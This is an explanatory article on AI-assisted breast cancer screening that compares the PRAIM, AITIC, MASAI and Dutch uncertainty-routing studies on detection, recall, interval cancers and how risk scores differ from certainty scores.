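The tags probably saved time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. But the tags may also have made them less careful. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where radiologists read without the AI, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 0.23 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce this pattern, though the numbers are small and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the groups. Even if the tags caused the whole difference, they would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer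 than the warnings helped them find.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI software at first couldn't zoom all four images together and its annotations didn't display well in other programs. As a result, a larger share of scans were tagged normal in the AI group than in the group read without AI (59% against 53%).

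Eisemann and colleagues called this a severe selection bias and changed their analysis plan. They reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on the radiologists who read the scans.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

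Before statistical adjustment, detection was about 8% higher with AI and recall was 16% higher. After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recall was about the same, so the finding that AI caused no extra recalls depends entirely on the adjustment.

The correction held up in several checks, including a placebo analysis that found a difference of only 0.8% where there should have been none. But it can't rule out that radiologists switched software for other reasons. If they also switched when a scan looked suspicious at first glance, the control group would still contain too many cancers and recalls. The study would then understate the AI's effect on detection but make its effect on recall look better than it was.

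More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether finding more cancers leads to fewer interval cancers.

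### Scans that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall would have been 15% lower.

A Spanish trial, AITIC, has since tested this kind of workflow on new patients. According to an abstract on cancer.fr, 31,301 women took part between March 2022 and January 2024, and the AI excluded low-risk scans from reading. Every woman's scans also went through standard double reading, which served as the comparison and protected her if the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists had to read only about a third of the scans in the AI workflow. Detection rose by 15%, close to the German calculation,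 but recall rose by nearly 15% instead of falling. The trial doesn't refute the calculation, because the two programmes used different software and the Spanish radiologists also had AI help with the scans they read, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on fewer recalls.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence, because it randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale set so that each score would cover roughly a tenth of scans. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans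 with scores of 8 or more. Readers had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines the two papers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
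|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise. They fell by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The result is narrowly non-inferior, because the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 20%.

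The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The sensitivity figures can't distinguish between these, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of carcinoma in situ, which is somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

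Routing by risk explains why fewer readings were needed, but probably not why more cancers were detected. About 93% of the women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two, which by itself should have led to more missed cancers. The scores and marks that radiologists saw are a more likely cause. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making readers more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The trial tested routing, scores and marks together, so its results can't separate their effects.

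### A risk score is not a certainty score

A risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely the model's answer is to be right. A hospital that asked for a second reader when the probability of cancer was above 5% would be routing patients by risk, while one that did so when the model's certainty was below 90% would be routing them by certainty.

| Probability of cancer | Model's label and certainty | Readers under the risk rule | Readers under the certainty rule |
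|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Normal, 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 8% | Normal, 92% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | Either, 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 97% | Cancer, 97% | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows the clearest difference, because the model is sure and the woman is almost certainly ill. But few women in a screening programme have such a high probability of cancer. In MASAI, 3,800 scans had a risk score of 10. Even if all 338 cancers found at screening were in this group, only 9% of these women had a detected cancer. Radiologists recalled 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk, so screening found cancer in at most 39% of them.

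When nearly every scan has a predicted probability of cancer below 50%, the scans with the highest probabilities are also those whose "normal" label is least certain. MASAI's rule was therefore close to routing by the simplest certainty score, the probability of the most likely label. The trial is good evidence that a programme can use a model's score to allocate radiologists' time. It provides no evidence about ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or other separate estimates of how far to trust that score, because it didn't use any. Leibig and colleagues' simulation has the same limitation, since it defined a "confident" prediction as a very low or very high malignancy score.

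A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom built a system that outputs a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. Two radiologists read the scan if the uncertainty is high. Verboom argues in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that the probability alone can be a poor guide to certainty because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The team tested eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). They chose the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the scan. That measure is calculated from a probability of cancer, so it isn't wholly separate from risk.

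The study used half of 41,469 stored scans to set the cut-offs and the other half to test them. The AI was certain on 38% of scans and decided those alone. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recall was nearly unchanged. The AI was much better at separating women with cancer from those without when it was certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). Cancer was about equally common in the two groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000, so the rule was clearly not just sorting women by risk.

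This was another simulation based on stored readings, and radiologists might read a scan differently if they knew the AI had deferred it. The rule would also have left 19% of recall decisions to the AI alone, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

### When the radiologist is the one who is unsure

In an October 2026 study from Iran, *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by having the AI settle the cases that radiologists found uncertain. Four radiologists with two to five years of experience in mammography each read 300 cases, a fifth of them cancers. They read each case alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. An answer counted as uncertain if the radiologist chose "incomplete assessment" or "probably benign", which happened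 about 14% of the time.

| Who decides | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 83.0% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's output | 84.0% |
| The same, but the AI decides uncertain cases | 84.3% |
| Whichever of the two is more suspicious | 88.4% |

The first two rows show radiologists' actual decisions. The researchers calculated the others afterwards by combining the radiologists' answers with the AI's. The third row shows what would have happened if the AI had overruled the radiologists on the cases they found uncertain, which would have gained 0.3 points over ordinary AI help. It doesn't test showing AI only to unsure radiologists, because all of them saw the AI's output on every case.

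The gain in sensitivity depends on how the analysis treats uncertain answers. Sensitivity is 70.5% when the AI decides them, compared with either 54.8% or 67.3% for unaided radiologists. The gain is therefore about 16 or 3 percentage points, and the smaller gain isn't statistically significant. The abstract also reports a sensitivity of 83.9% and a specificity of 91.1%, but no single arrangement achieved both. The sensitivity comes from the last row of the table, where specificity was 81.5%, and the specificity comes from the row above it.

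The AI alone had a higher AUROC than the radiologists with AI help (the paper gives both 85.9% and 88.1%), so almost any rule that gave the AI more weight might have improved the results. The study also excluded cases that expert radiologists had originally rated "probably benign", which presumably included many of the hardest ones.

### What programme outcomes measure

Screening programmes count detected cancers, recalls, readings and interval cancers. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), these outcomes reflect what radiologists do with the AI's output. ECE is also hard to interpret when a disease is rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a model that estimates every woman's risk at twice its true value has an ECE of 0.006, which looks excellent.

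Konuk and colleagues propose a joint error rate that includes the radiologists, but it would not have shown the main finding of MASAI. If every unnecessary recall and every interval cancer counts as one error, the rate was 1.61% with AI and 1.62% without. Most errors in both groups were unnecessary recalls, and finding another cancer at screening lowers the rate only if that cancer would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer.

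Net benefit would be higher in the AI group, because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with almost no additional false alarms. But the advantage is this clear only if finding each of those cancers early helped the woman. If only avoided interval cancers count as a benefit, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain.

A trial also tests only one rule, whereas a joint risk-coverage curve shows results for every cut-off. The AI's coverage was zero in MASAI and PRAIM because at least one radiologist read every scan. Researchers still need simulations to choose which cut-off to test, and the usual methods of choosing seldom involve explicitly weighing missed cancers against false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review from January 2026, lists a simulation in which researchers picked a cut-off score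 that would exclude about half of all scans.

Calibration matters when such a rule is used at a new site. MASAI's software was meant to put about 10% of scans in the highest risk group but put only 7.2% there, so fewer women than planned had two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where its output did not affect care. The patients or images differed enough from earlier data that the cut-offs needed recalibrating.

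### Has a trial randomised the uncertainty method?

None of these studies tested whether one uncertainty measure is better for patients than another. MASAI randomised women to AI or no AI, and used the same scoring method and routing rule for everyone in the AI group. PRAIM let radiologists choose whether to use AI, and AITIC compared one AI workflow with double reading. Verboom's team compared several uncertainty measures, but only on stored scans. Verboom would like to see a prospective trial of the hybrid strategy to measure how much reading time it saves, but that trial wouldn't compare the measures' effects on patients either. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare AI with no AI. The difference between two uncertainty measures would probably be smaller, so a trial to detect it would probably need even more women.
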